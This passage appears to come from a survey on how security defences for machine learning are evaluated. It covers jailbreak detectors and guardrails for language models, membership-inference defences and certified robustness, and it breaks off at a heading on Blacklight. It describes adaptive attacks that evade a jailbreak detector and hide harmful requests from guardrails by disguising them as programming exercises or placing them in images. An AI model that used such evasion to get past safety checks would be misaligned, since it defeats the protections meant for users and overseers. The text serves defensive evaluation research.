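Here x is the list of numbers for the new prompt, μ is the average list for normal prompts, and Σ records how much each number varies and how closely each pair is related. Suppose the list has two numbers, each with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt that scores 0.6 on both is at a distance of about 1.0, which is ordinary. A prompt that scores 0.6 and 0.4 is at a distance of about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself. Derya and Sunar found that their attack on JBShield left this sort of mismatch between layers.

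The new defence almost always gave the researchers' earlier attack a higher distance than normal prompts. That attack was already fixed, so they also designed one against the new defence, with full knowledge of how it worked. The new attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

Reporting the effort an attack takes makes the result more informative than a success rate alone. But a thirteenfold increase is small by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, who would not consider a day of computing on a cluster a serious obstacle. The designers also measured the 7% themselves, as JBShield's designers did with their 0%. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which attackers got past other detectors based on the same distance. They expect theirs to be harder to evade because an attacker must suppress the refusal signal to get a harmful answer, yet keep it looking normal to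 avoid detection. Nobody can know how hard it is to do both until other people have tried.

### Whose refusals the tests count

All of these results treat the defence and the model behind it as one system. Many defences are guardrails, separate filters that block harmful requests before they reach a model. The model may also refuse requests itself, and if a test counts only refusals or successful attacks, the guardrail gets credit for the model's refusals too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals. A guardrail returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, so the researchers could count the blocks exactly.

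They tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two models that accept text and images. They disguised harmful requests, for example as a programming exercise, and sent 100 in each setting. The settings differed in what input the guardrail received.

| What the guardrail received | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
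| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setting in the last row can't occur in real use. An attacker sends only the disguised version, and if the guardrail could recover the original from it, the disguise would already have failed. But a researcher running a test has both versions, and the software may pass the undisguised one to the guardrail by mistake. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time when the guardrail read the undisguised version, compared with 25% to 48% when it read what the attacker had actually sent.

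The error can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO, a defence that has the model check its own answer and, if necessary, write a new one from a description of the image. In one test, ECSO appeared to cut attack success by 63 points. When it received only what an attacker would send, the cut was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The two results differed by 18 to 60 points in six of seven combinations of model and attack. Some of the tests ran on different days, which may have affected the difference, but it was still 23 to 49 points when the researchers repeated four of them on the same prompts. A third defence, which votes among answers to several rewordings of a request, showed no such difference.

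Zhang and colleagues traced the mistake to published code. ECSO's reference software stores each request in a single field, so it can't distinguish the attacker's version from the original. Zhang and colleagues found the same limitation in four other test programs and in the benchmark itself. Researchers who reuse this code unchanged will repeat the error, and artifact evaluators who rerun it will reproduce the inflated figure.

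Zhang and colleagues stress that the guardrail's share does not measure how much harm it prevents. If a guardrail blocks 98 requests and the model would have refused 60 of them, the guardrail prevented at most 38 harmful answers. To find out how many the model would have refused, a tester has to run the same attacks without the guardrail.

The difference matters when someone moves the guardrail to another model. When harmful requests were in images, a guardrail that reads images and one that reads only text looked about equally safe in front of a cautious model. All 100 requests were refused with the image-reading guardrail, and 91 of 100 with the text-only one. But the image-reading guardrail blocked 99 requests itself, while the text-only one blocked none, so the model made all 91 refusals. In front of Pixtral, a model that answers many such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with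 no guardrail, 2% with the image-reading guardrail, and 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails.

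## Membership-inference defences: when the measure hides the failure

Most of the defences so far protect a model's behaviour, but defences against membership inference protect the people whose data trained it. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model's training data included it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, finding that the data included a person's record reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on than on similar records outside the training data.

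Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any training result by no more than a set factor, written e^ε. The usual way to get it is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. The noise makes models less accurate. Chen and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, measured an average loss of 23.8 percentage points at ε = 4. Designers have therefore looked for defences that reduce accuracy only slightly and are supported by experiments instead of a proof. Three of these appeared at the main security conferences.

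### MemGuard, SELENA and HAMP

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, ACM CCS 2019) adds noise to the confidence scores that a classifier returns. Attackers often train a second classifier to infer from those scores whether a record was in the training data. The noise turns the scores into an adversarial example against that second classifier, without changing the predicted label. On a set of location records, the best attack was right 81.1% of the time without the defence. With enough noise, every attack tested did no better than guessing, including two adaptive attacks, one that trained on noisy scores and one that rounded the scores to one decimal place.

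Both adaptive attacks still relied on the scores, but an attacker can use the predicted label alone. For example, the attacker can shift a photograph by a few pixels in various directions and count how often the classifier still labels it correctly. The classifier does so more often for photographs it trained on. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that MemGuard had almost no effect on such attacks. A reviewer could have predicted this from the design, because MemGuard never changes a label. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) had already urged designers to test against attackers who know the defence.

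*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021; USENIX Security 2022) introduced SELENA, a defence that tries to make a model behave the same way on members, the records it was trained on, as on other records. Tang and colleagues trained 25 models, leaving each record out of the training data for 10 of them. Those 10 models predict the record's label, and a final model trains on the averaged predictions. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who queries the 25-model ensemble once, with the exact record, can do no better than guess whether it is a member. They also designed adaptive attacks on the final model. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack they found in each case.

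| Data | No defence | MemGuard | SELENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.3% |
| Hospital records | 66.0% | 64.7% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 74.8% | 69.9% | 58.3% |

SELENA cost at most 3.9 points of classification accuracy.

HAMP, by Chen and Pattabiraman (NDSS 2024), makes a model less confident in all its predictions. It trains the model on softened labels, such as 60% for the right class instead of 100%, and penalises confident predictions. When someone queries the trained model, HAMP replaces the scores with those for a random input, rearranged to match the original order. Scores of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 might become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

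### What average accuracy hides

The figures for MemGuard and SELENA are averages over everyone in the test. Suppose a test has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. An attacker identifies 10 members with certainty and guesses the other 1,990 at random. The attacker should be right about 1,005 times out of 2,000 (10 + 995), or 50.25%. Guessing alone scores 50%, so the defence looks almost perfect, yet the attacker knows for certain that those 10 people are in the data.

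SELENA's 54.3% is just as ambiguous. An attacker could get that score by identifying 172 of the 1,000 members with certainty and guessing the rest, or by having a 54.3% chance of being right about each person.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure that separates these cases. The tester fixes the false-positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly named as members, at a very low level such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate, the share of members correctly named. In the example, the attacker may wrongly name at most one of the 1,000 non-members. Naming only the 10 certain members gives a true-positive rate of 1%, ten times what guessing would achieve.

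An attack can also look better on average than it does at low false-positive rates. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) describes one that ranked a random member above a random non-member 61% of the time, but at those rates it identified hardly any more members than guessing would.

Carlini and Chien's group also introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which is ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many copies of the model, half with the record and half without, and fits a bell curve to the scores from each half. If p is the confidence in the record's label, the score is log(p/(1 − p)). The attacker then computes

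likelihood ratio = (height of the "with" curve at the real model's score) / (height of the "without" curve there)

Suppose a photograph of a person is mislabelled "truck". Copies of the model trained on it have an average score of 2, the others have an average of −3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model gives 1.5, the ratio is about 22,000, and the attacker can be nearly certain that the photograph was in the training data. For an ordinary photograph of a truck, the averages might be 4 and 3.5, with the same standard deviation. A score of 4 then gives a ratio of 1.13, which is almost no evidence either way.

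Chen and Pattabiraman evaluated HAMP carefully by the standards of 2023, testing it with LiRA, label-only attacks and the new measure. Averaged over five data sets, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 13.48% to 0.8%, while the model lost only 0.46 points of accuracy.

### One exposed person in a large data set

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (ACM CCS 2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue that the new measure still hides failures because it too is a share of all members. Their deliberately absurd example is a defence called "name and shame", which announces whether one person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 members, the attacker's true-positive rate is 0.004%. Adding more people to the data lowers that rate further but does not protect the person the defence names.

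Real data has a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, and computed a separate true-positive rate for each image across the models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true-positive rate was about 4% over the whole data set but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

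Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries, records chosen to be about as vulnerable as the worst real one. They trained 64 models per defence and put each canary in the training data of half of them. They then attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as the attacker's copies. This gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

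The measured true-positive rate depends heavily on the choice of canaries. On undefended models, it was only 63% for the 500 most vulnerable real images, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the 99.9% rate of the single most vulnerable image.

### Five defences under a targeted attack

Aerni and colleagues left out MemGuard because others had already defeated it. They tested HAMP, SELENA and three other approaches:

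- RelaxLoss, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely
- data-free distillation, in which the final model trains only on synthetic images
- self-supervised learning, in which most of the training ignores the labels

The last of these is not a published privacy defence. The paper includes it to show how an unusual training method can make a standard attack give misleading results.

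They adapted the attack where a defence seemed to interfere with LiRA. HAMP disguises its scores, so they used only the labels it gave to 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image. For self-supervised learning, they measured how similarly the model represented two altered copies of one image, since training rewards that similarity. They used ordinary LiRA on the other three defences.

They also adapted the canaries. Self-supervised models hardly learn wrong labels, so their canaries were photographs from a different collection, ImageNet. SELENA needed mislabelled images with near-duplicates. Suppose the data contains a picture of a cat labelled "dog" and an almost identical picture labelled "cat". To relabel the second picture, SELENA uses 10 models that did not train on it, but on average six of them did train on the first. Those six tend to label the second picture "dog", and the final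 model learns that label. An attacker who sees the final model answer "dog" for the second picture can infer that the mislabelled one was in the data.

Tang and colleagues noted this weakness in the SELENA paper and argued in an appendix that such pairs are rare. In CIFAR-100, only 6 of 50,000 training images had a differently labelled test image within the smallest distance they checked. Six records barely affect an average, but their rarity does not protect the people they belong to. Aerni and colleagues found natural examples in CIFAR-10 too.

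The table gives true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The usual test applies LiRA to randomly chosen images, and the targeted test combines the canaries with the adapted attacks. Classification accuracy is from the targeted test.

| Method | Usual test | Targeted test | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
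| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

For the five approaches without proofs, the usual test understated leakage by a factor of 7 to 56. It also ranked them incorrectly. Data-free distillation appeared to be the most private of the five but was nearly the least private. Some earlier papers had argued that such methods were private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals.

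The increase comes partly from the label-only attack and partly from the canaries. With HAMP, switching to that attack nearly tripled the leakage on ordinary images. SELENA's 52.7% is close to the maximum possible in this set-up, because each near-duplicate was present only half the time. When the duplicates were always present, the rate was 99.7%, though Aerni and colleagues consider that set-up less realistic.

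The defences gave some protection. The attack caught every canary when the model was undefended, and HAMP cut that to 28.5%. The results do not directly refute SELENA's published figures, which were average accuracies on other data sets and which Tang and colleagues may have measured correctly. They do undermine the conclusion that SELENA gives its members strong privacy, because a low average could not have established that.

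### A tuned baseline

Designers usually justify a defence that has no proof by showing that it keeps more accuracy than DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues found that the papers in their five case studies used weak versions of DP-SGD for this comparison, none of which exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reached 91.1% with DP-SGD by using newer training techniques and much less noise. At that accuracy, 9.5% of canaries leaked, while the defences that were at least as accurate leaked more than five times as much.

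Tuning DP-SGD for higher accuracy left it without a meaningful privacy guarantee. Under differential privacy, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most about e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limit is 0.27%. The medium-accuracy baseline had an ε above 3,000 and the high-accuracy one above 100 million, so the limit ruled out nothing. Aerni and colleagues acknowledge this and treat DP-SGD as another defence supported only by experiments. They reason that designers who have given up guarantees can't fairly demand them of a competing defence.

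The baseline's 9.5% has the same weakness as the figures it replaces, because a better attack could raise it. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result, but used only LiRA, since they knew of no stronger attack on a finished DP-SGD model. When they pushed DP-SGD to 91.8% accuracy, it stopped protecting the canaries, and SELENA leaked less and was more accurate. They suspect that no method can combine such high accuracy with privacy for the most unusual records, because a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

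### Whether worst cases overstate the risk

Planted canaries are artificial, and most people's records are nothing like them. A hospital that wants to know how many patients an attack would expose needs the average. Aerni and colleagues reply that a person wants to know whether the model leaks *their* record, and isn't reassured that everyone else's is safe. Both figures are useful, but a defence advertised as protecting individuals should have to report the risk to individual records.

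Aerni and colleagues compared their canaries with the worst real image only for undefended models, so they did not show that any real CIFAR-10 image leaks as much under HAMP or RelaxLoss as the canaries did. They also used a single data set and gave the attacker direct access to the inner layers of the self-supervised models. With access to the outputs alone, the SimCLR attack identified 7.1% of ordinary images, only slightly more than LiRA's 5.8%.

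Other critics doubt that membership inference is much of a threat at all. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that tests usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas real training data covers a small part of the population. If p is the share of members among the people an attacker checks, the share of accusations that are correct is

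precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to HAMP's two results, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Share of members | Precision at a TPR of 2.1% | Precision at a TPR of 28.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 70.0% | 96.9% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 74.2% |

Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members. HAMP protects typical records by that test, but not records as vulnerable as the canaries. When only 1% of candidates are members, a quarter of the canaries that the attack labels as members are not members.

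They also require the training data to cover a whole population, because otherwise an accused person could say the record belongs to someone similar. This requirement makes sense when an attacker wants to learn a hidden detail about someone, but it is too strict for a model trained only on patients of an addiction clinic, where membership is itself the secret, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that LiRA becomes much weaker when the model's owner uses standard methods against overfitting and the attacker has to set the threshold without knowing which records were in the training data. The records it flags at very low false-positive rates also change a lot from one training run to the next, so an attacker with only one model to attack may not know which flags to trust. These findings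 are good reasons to doubt forecasts of real attacks, but weaker reasons to prefer average results when comparing defences, because a low average can still include a few records that leak every time.

### Use of the measure since 2024

Attack papers have largely adopted the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as their measure. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls it the convention in recent work, and *DIME* (2026), which attacks image generators, reports it at a false-positive rate of 1%. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses 0.1%. But it recommends a different measure for a copyright owner searching for stolen works, who would rather check some false alarms than miss a theft.

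There is less evidence that designers of new defences have adopted the measure, though HAMP's designers used it in 2023. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to an existing defence, on genetic data from a NIST challenge. At ε = 10, neither of two attacks identified any members at low false-positive rates. At ε = 200, the stronger attack identified 30.8% of them at a false-positive rate of at most 1%, while the weaker attack still identified none, so a tester with only the weaker attack would have seen no difference between the two settings. These percentages are rough because the test had only 116 records. They are also averages over all the records, the form of the measure that Aerni and colleagues criticise.

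Weak attack papers make this harder, since a defence can pass a test only because the attack never worked. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) criticised that literature in *SoK*, a survey of membership inference against language models. The survey appeared at the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning in 2025, according to the references in *Fast-MIA* (2025). Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, summarises the survey as finding that papers surged after the release of the GPT models and that many claimed strong results from weak or flawed evaluations.

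One basic control is to draw members and non-members from the same source, as *DIME* does. If all the members are news articles from before 2023 and all the non-members are later ones, an attack can score well by separating the articles by date, without detecting anything the model memorised. A defence tested against that attack would look useless or effective for reasons unrelated to privacy.

Zhang argues that the field holds defences to a stricter standard than attacks. The bibliographies of 16 surveys list two to three and a half times as many attack papers as defence papers from the four main security conferences. These counts reflect what survey authors cite, so they can't show how reviewers treat submissions. MemGuard, a defence, passed review at one of those conferences without being tested against an attacker who ignores the model's confidence scores.

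## PixelDP: what a proof lets reviewers check

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) presents PixelDP, a defence that uses the mathematics of differential privacy to stop small changes to an image from affecting its label. IEEE S&P published the paper in 2019. PixelDP is a certified defence, meaning it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output. Reviewers could therefore check its main claim by working through the proof, without having to devise an attack that might break the defence.

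### How noise limits an attacker

Differential privacy normally limits the influence of single records in a database. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. To classify an image, PixelDP goes through four steps:

1. It adds random noise to the image, or to the output of one of the network's first layers.
2. The rest of the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each class.
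3. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and averages the scores.
4. It picks the class with the highest average and checks whether the lead is big enough for a certificate.

The designer chooses an attack size L and sets the noise in proportion to both L and the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, which is the most they can magnify a change in the image. The layers after the noise can be of any kind, so Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of a ready-made classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. No earlier certified defence had worked at that scale.

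With the right amount of noise, every class's average score satisfies

average score for x ≤ e^ε × (average score for x′) + δ

for any two images x and x′ that differ by at most L. Here ε and δ are privacy parameters, and ε is not the perturbation budget. The budget is L.

Suppose the top class has an average score of at least a, and every other class has at most b. By the inequality, an attack can push the top score no lower than (a − δ)/e^ε and raise another score no higher than e^ε × b + δ. The label is safe if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

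a > e^(2ε) × b + (1 + e^ε) × δ

If ε is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and b is 0.20, the right-hand side is about 0.68.

| Top class's score, at least | Lowest it can fall under attack | Highest the runner-up can rise | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.394 | 0.380 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.364 | 0.380 | No |

The missing certificate in the second row does not mean that an adversarial example exists, only that this argument can't rule one out.

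PixelDP estimates the averages from a limited number of noisy runs, so a and b are the ends of confidence intervals. With 300 runs, ten classes and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 0.10, so a network needs measured averages of 0.80 and 0.10 to reach the bounds in the first row. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 runs to certify a prediction, and this took 42 times as long as making an ordinary prediction.

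### What reviewers could verify

The proof of the condition takes only a few lines of algebra. Reviewers still have to check that the network meets the theorem's assumptions, and the PixelDP paper points out where it might not. Unless something prevents it, training increases the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, because larger signals reduce the noise's effect, and the guarantee would then be void. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by rescaling those layers during training. Training invalidated the designers' analysis of defensive distillation in much the same way. Because the PixelDP paper describes both the problem and the fix, a reviewer knows which lines of code to read.

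A certificate is also easier to refute than an ordinary robustness claim, because a single adversarial example inside the certified distance shows that something is wrong. The cause may be a bug or bad luck in the noisy runs, and repeating the runs would show which.

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked their own defence, using Carlini and Wagner's method and averaging the gradients over 20 draws of the noise. An ImageNet model built for attacks of size 0.1 classified over 60% of images correctly under attacks of size 0.5, compared with 11% for the undefended model. The certificates don't cover attacks nearly this large, so a stronger attack could overturn this result, as it could any result based on a failed attack.

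### How much PixelDP certified

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate covering changes up to a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. In PixelDP's main results, the size of a change is its Euclidean distance from the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| ImageNet model | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
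|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5% | None |
| Built for L = 0.1 | 68.3% | 59% for changes below 0.09 |
| Built for L = 0.3 | 57.7% | 40% for changes up to 0.2 |

These changes are tiny. Each image has about 268,000 colour values, and within a distance of 0.09 an attacker can change about 530 of them by one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who spread the change evenly across all the values could not move any of them by a whole level.

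### Tighter bounds from the same noise

A year after the first version of the PixelDP paper, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that noisy classifiers are always more robust than PixelDP's guarantee indicates. They dropped differential privacy from the argument and gave the general method the name randomised smoothing. The classifier now votes for one class on each noisy copy. If the top class wins with probability at least p₁ and no other class exceeds p₂, the label cannot change within a distance of

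R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.20. The formula gives 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.84), or about 0.34. For the same votes and noise, PixelDP's condition with δ = 0.05 certifies a distance of only about 0.10.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance from these probabilities alone. One way to make progress was to build classifiers that cope better with noise. In 2022, Carlini and others used an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues improved on this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) by training the classifier on the cases where the generator's mistakes harmed classification most. The table shows certified accuracy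 on ImageNet.

| Largest change | Cohen and colleagues | 2022 method, as measured by Hedayatnia and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The results in the last two columns come from 100 test images, so a gap of a few points between them means little. The progress since 2019 is much larger than that.

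Smoothing is slow, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The main alternative is a network whose output never changes by more than its input does, so the winning class's lead directly gives a safe distance. These certificates are certain in theory, but they cover fewer images. The two-billion-parameter model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has a certified accuracy of 22.4% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.0, about a third of what smoothing achieves. For max-norm budgets, recent gains have been small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) beats the best earlier networks of the usual type by 0.37 points on average.

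A valid proof does not guarantee a fair comparison with other work. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5 and says this is better than every baseline it tested. Hedayatnia and colleagues had reported 56% at that distance eight months earlier, though they used large pretrained models. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) more openly acknowledges that methods using image generators certify more of ImageNet, and argues for its own method on the grounds that it is 9 to 12 times faster.

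Researchers still use PixelDP's guarantee as a baseline. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes it in a comparison on CIFAR-10 that measures an attack by the sum of its pixel changes. For attacks that total 0.5, PixelDP's bound certifies 55.7% of images when the classifier was trained on noisy images and 10.6% when it was not. The theorem holds in both cases, but it certifies very little for a classifier that performs poorly on noisy images.

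### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that rounding can make a certificate false, using a one-line classifier. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from a number, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original number. In exact arithmetic the answer is always yes. On a computer, it is yes for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The proof depends on noise blurring the difference between the two numbers, but rounding makes them distinguishable. Smoothing certified that the answer would stay the same within a distance of 1.26 from 210/255, yet 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the opposite answer.

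Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 3, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They worry that a company could use such a model to deceive a safety regulator. Their corrected procedure needs almost no extra computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as before, so the flaw is so far more a concern for deliberate cheating than for honest results.

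Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples at the edge of the certified distance, sometimes inside it only by the 13th decimal place, without needing a specially built model. The search succeeded in up to 15% of cases on an MNIST network certified by a well-known verification program. The rate was lower, but not zero, when they also allowed for rounding in measuring the change. They recommend interval arithmetic, in which the program tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number it computes.

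Interval arithmetic still leaves a gap if the certified network runs on different hardware, because the verifier examines the network as a mathematical function and the user runs a slightly different one. Different machines may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only on particular systems. The networks misled every verifier the researchers tested, including ones based on interval arithmetic.

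Attackers can also exploit the small failure rate of smoothing. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that someone could submit the same altered image repeatedly until PixelDP wrongly certifies it. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%.

### Attacks the proof does not cover

A certificate covers only the kind of change named in the theorem. At the largest distance in the ImageNet table, 3.0, an attacker can turn only nine colour values from black to white. Lecuyer and colleagues mention an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign, which would change far more values. Such attacks are often easier than subtle ones. Zhang and colleagues, whose altered images fooled commercial models, note that physical stickers or unusual inputs often achieve the same result.

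Some certified defences are designed for stickers. PatchCleanser, from USENIX Security 2022, covers parts of the image with masks and compares the classifier's answers. The masks are large enough and overlap enough that at least one hides the whole sticker, wherever it is. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no sticker up to the stated size can change the final answer. The proof doesn't cover a faint change spread over the whole image.

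A certificate can also cover smaller changes under a different measure of distance. A certificate for Euclidean distance R covers max-norm changes only up to R/√d, where d is the number of colour values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so covering the usual max-norm budget of 8/255 requires a certified Euclidean distance of about 1.74. Hedayatnia and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results only up to a distance of 1.0, where they certify 46.6% of images.

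### Whether certificates make a system secure

The formula for converting between measures comes from *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), an ICML position paper in which Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate shows how far an input is from one with a different label, but not that the current label is right. If an attacker exceeds the budget and redraws a 7 until the classifier is sure it is a 1, the system may certify the 1.

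In a research paper this does no harm, because certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled images. In deployment, nobody knows the correct label, and an operator may take the certificate as a sign that the input is clean. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and advise developers to reveal them only to trusted users. They also say that research code is rarely fit for deployment, and recommend a shared, carefully checked library like the one differential privacy researchers have built.

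Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. One is that even partial protection improves security. They accept this but think people who hear the word "guarantee" are likely to neglect other precautions. The other is that the methods are still for specialists, who understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists pass results on to people who don't understand them.

In the PixelDP paper, Lecuyer and colleagues suggested that a system could act only on certified predictions and leave the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certificate for changes of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under attack, the certified predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than the predictions of an adversarially trained model. Certificates can therefore provide a useful warning, even though they don't prove that labels are right. But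 the attack in that test only tried to change labels, and an attacker who also tried to obtain certificates might have done better.

Cullen and colleagues object mostly to how people present and use certificates, and do not dispute the theorems. A reviewer can act on these objections by asking authors to state the measure, the distance and the chance of error wherever they use the word "guarantee".

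### Adversarial training as a comparison

Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with the adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues. At the time, Lecuyer's group considered it the only unbroken defence without a proof. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, Madry's model was 87.3% accurate and PixelDP was 87.0% accurate. The two also did about equally well against attacks measured by Euclidean distance, up to a size of about 1.2.

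Madry and colleagues trained their model against max-norm attacks, and it resisted them better than PixelDP did, although it has no proof of robustness. PixelDP's accuracy was 8 points lower at an attack budget of 0.01 and zero at 0.06, where the other model still classified 22% of images correctly. PixelDP's theorem also applies to the max-norm, but Lecuyer and colleagues admit that the bounds it gives are too weak for a practical defence.

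Adversarial training has kept its reputation. Voráček and Hein wrote in 2022 that it was the only method without guarantees that seemed to work. The original claim was modest, and much of the robustness has survived years of attacks by many outside researchers. That is good evidence, but a program committee has none of it when a new defence arrives. Evidence for the original method also does not extend to new versions of it. Voráček and Hein add that many defences based on adversarial training proved much weaker than their designers had claimed, so a reviewer of the next one still needs to see an adaptive attack.

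## What happens to the published record after a break

Adversarial training earned its reputation after publication, as later attacks failed to break it. When later attacks on a defence succeed, readers of the original paper need to know. Whether they find out depends on where the attackers publish and what the publisher will add to the original paper.

### Where attackers publish

Some attackers publish at the conference that accepted the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did with their attack on defensive distillation. Choudhary and colleagues instead presented their attack on DataSentinel at a workshop. Carlini posted his attack on AI-Guardian online as a preprint, without peer review, and announced his attack on Sabre in a blog post.

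Peer review gives readers some assurance that an attack is sound, but it takes months. A blog post is much faster. When Sabre's designers sent Carlini their third version, he added his attack on it to the post within about a day. Posts and preprints are also easy to correct. After Fort found the bug in the attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, the attackers revised their report.

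A break can also appear in a paper that proposes a rival defence, as happened to the predecessor of Blacklight, a defence from USENIX Security 2022. Blacklight was itself broken later.

### Blacklight

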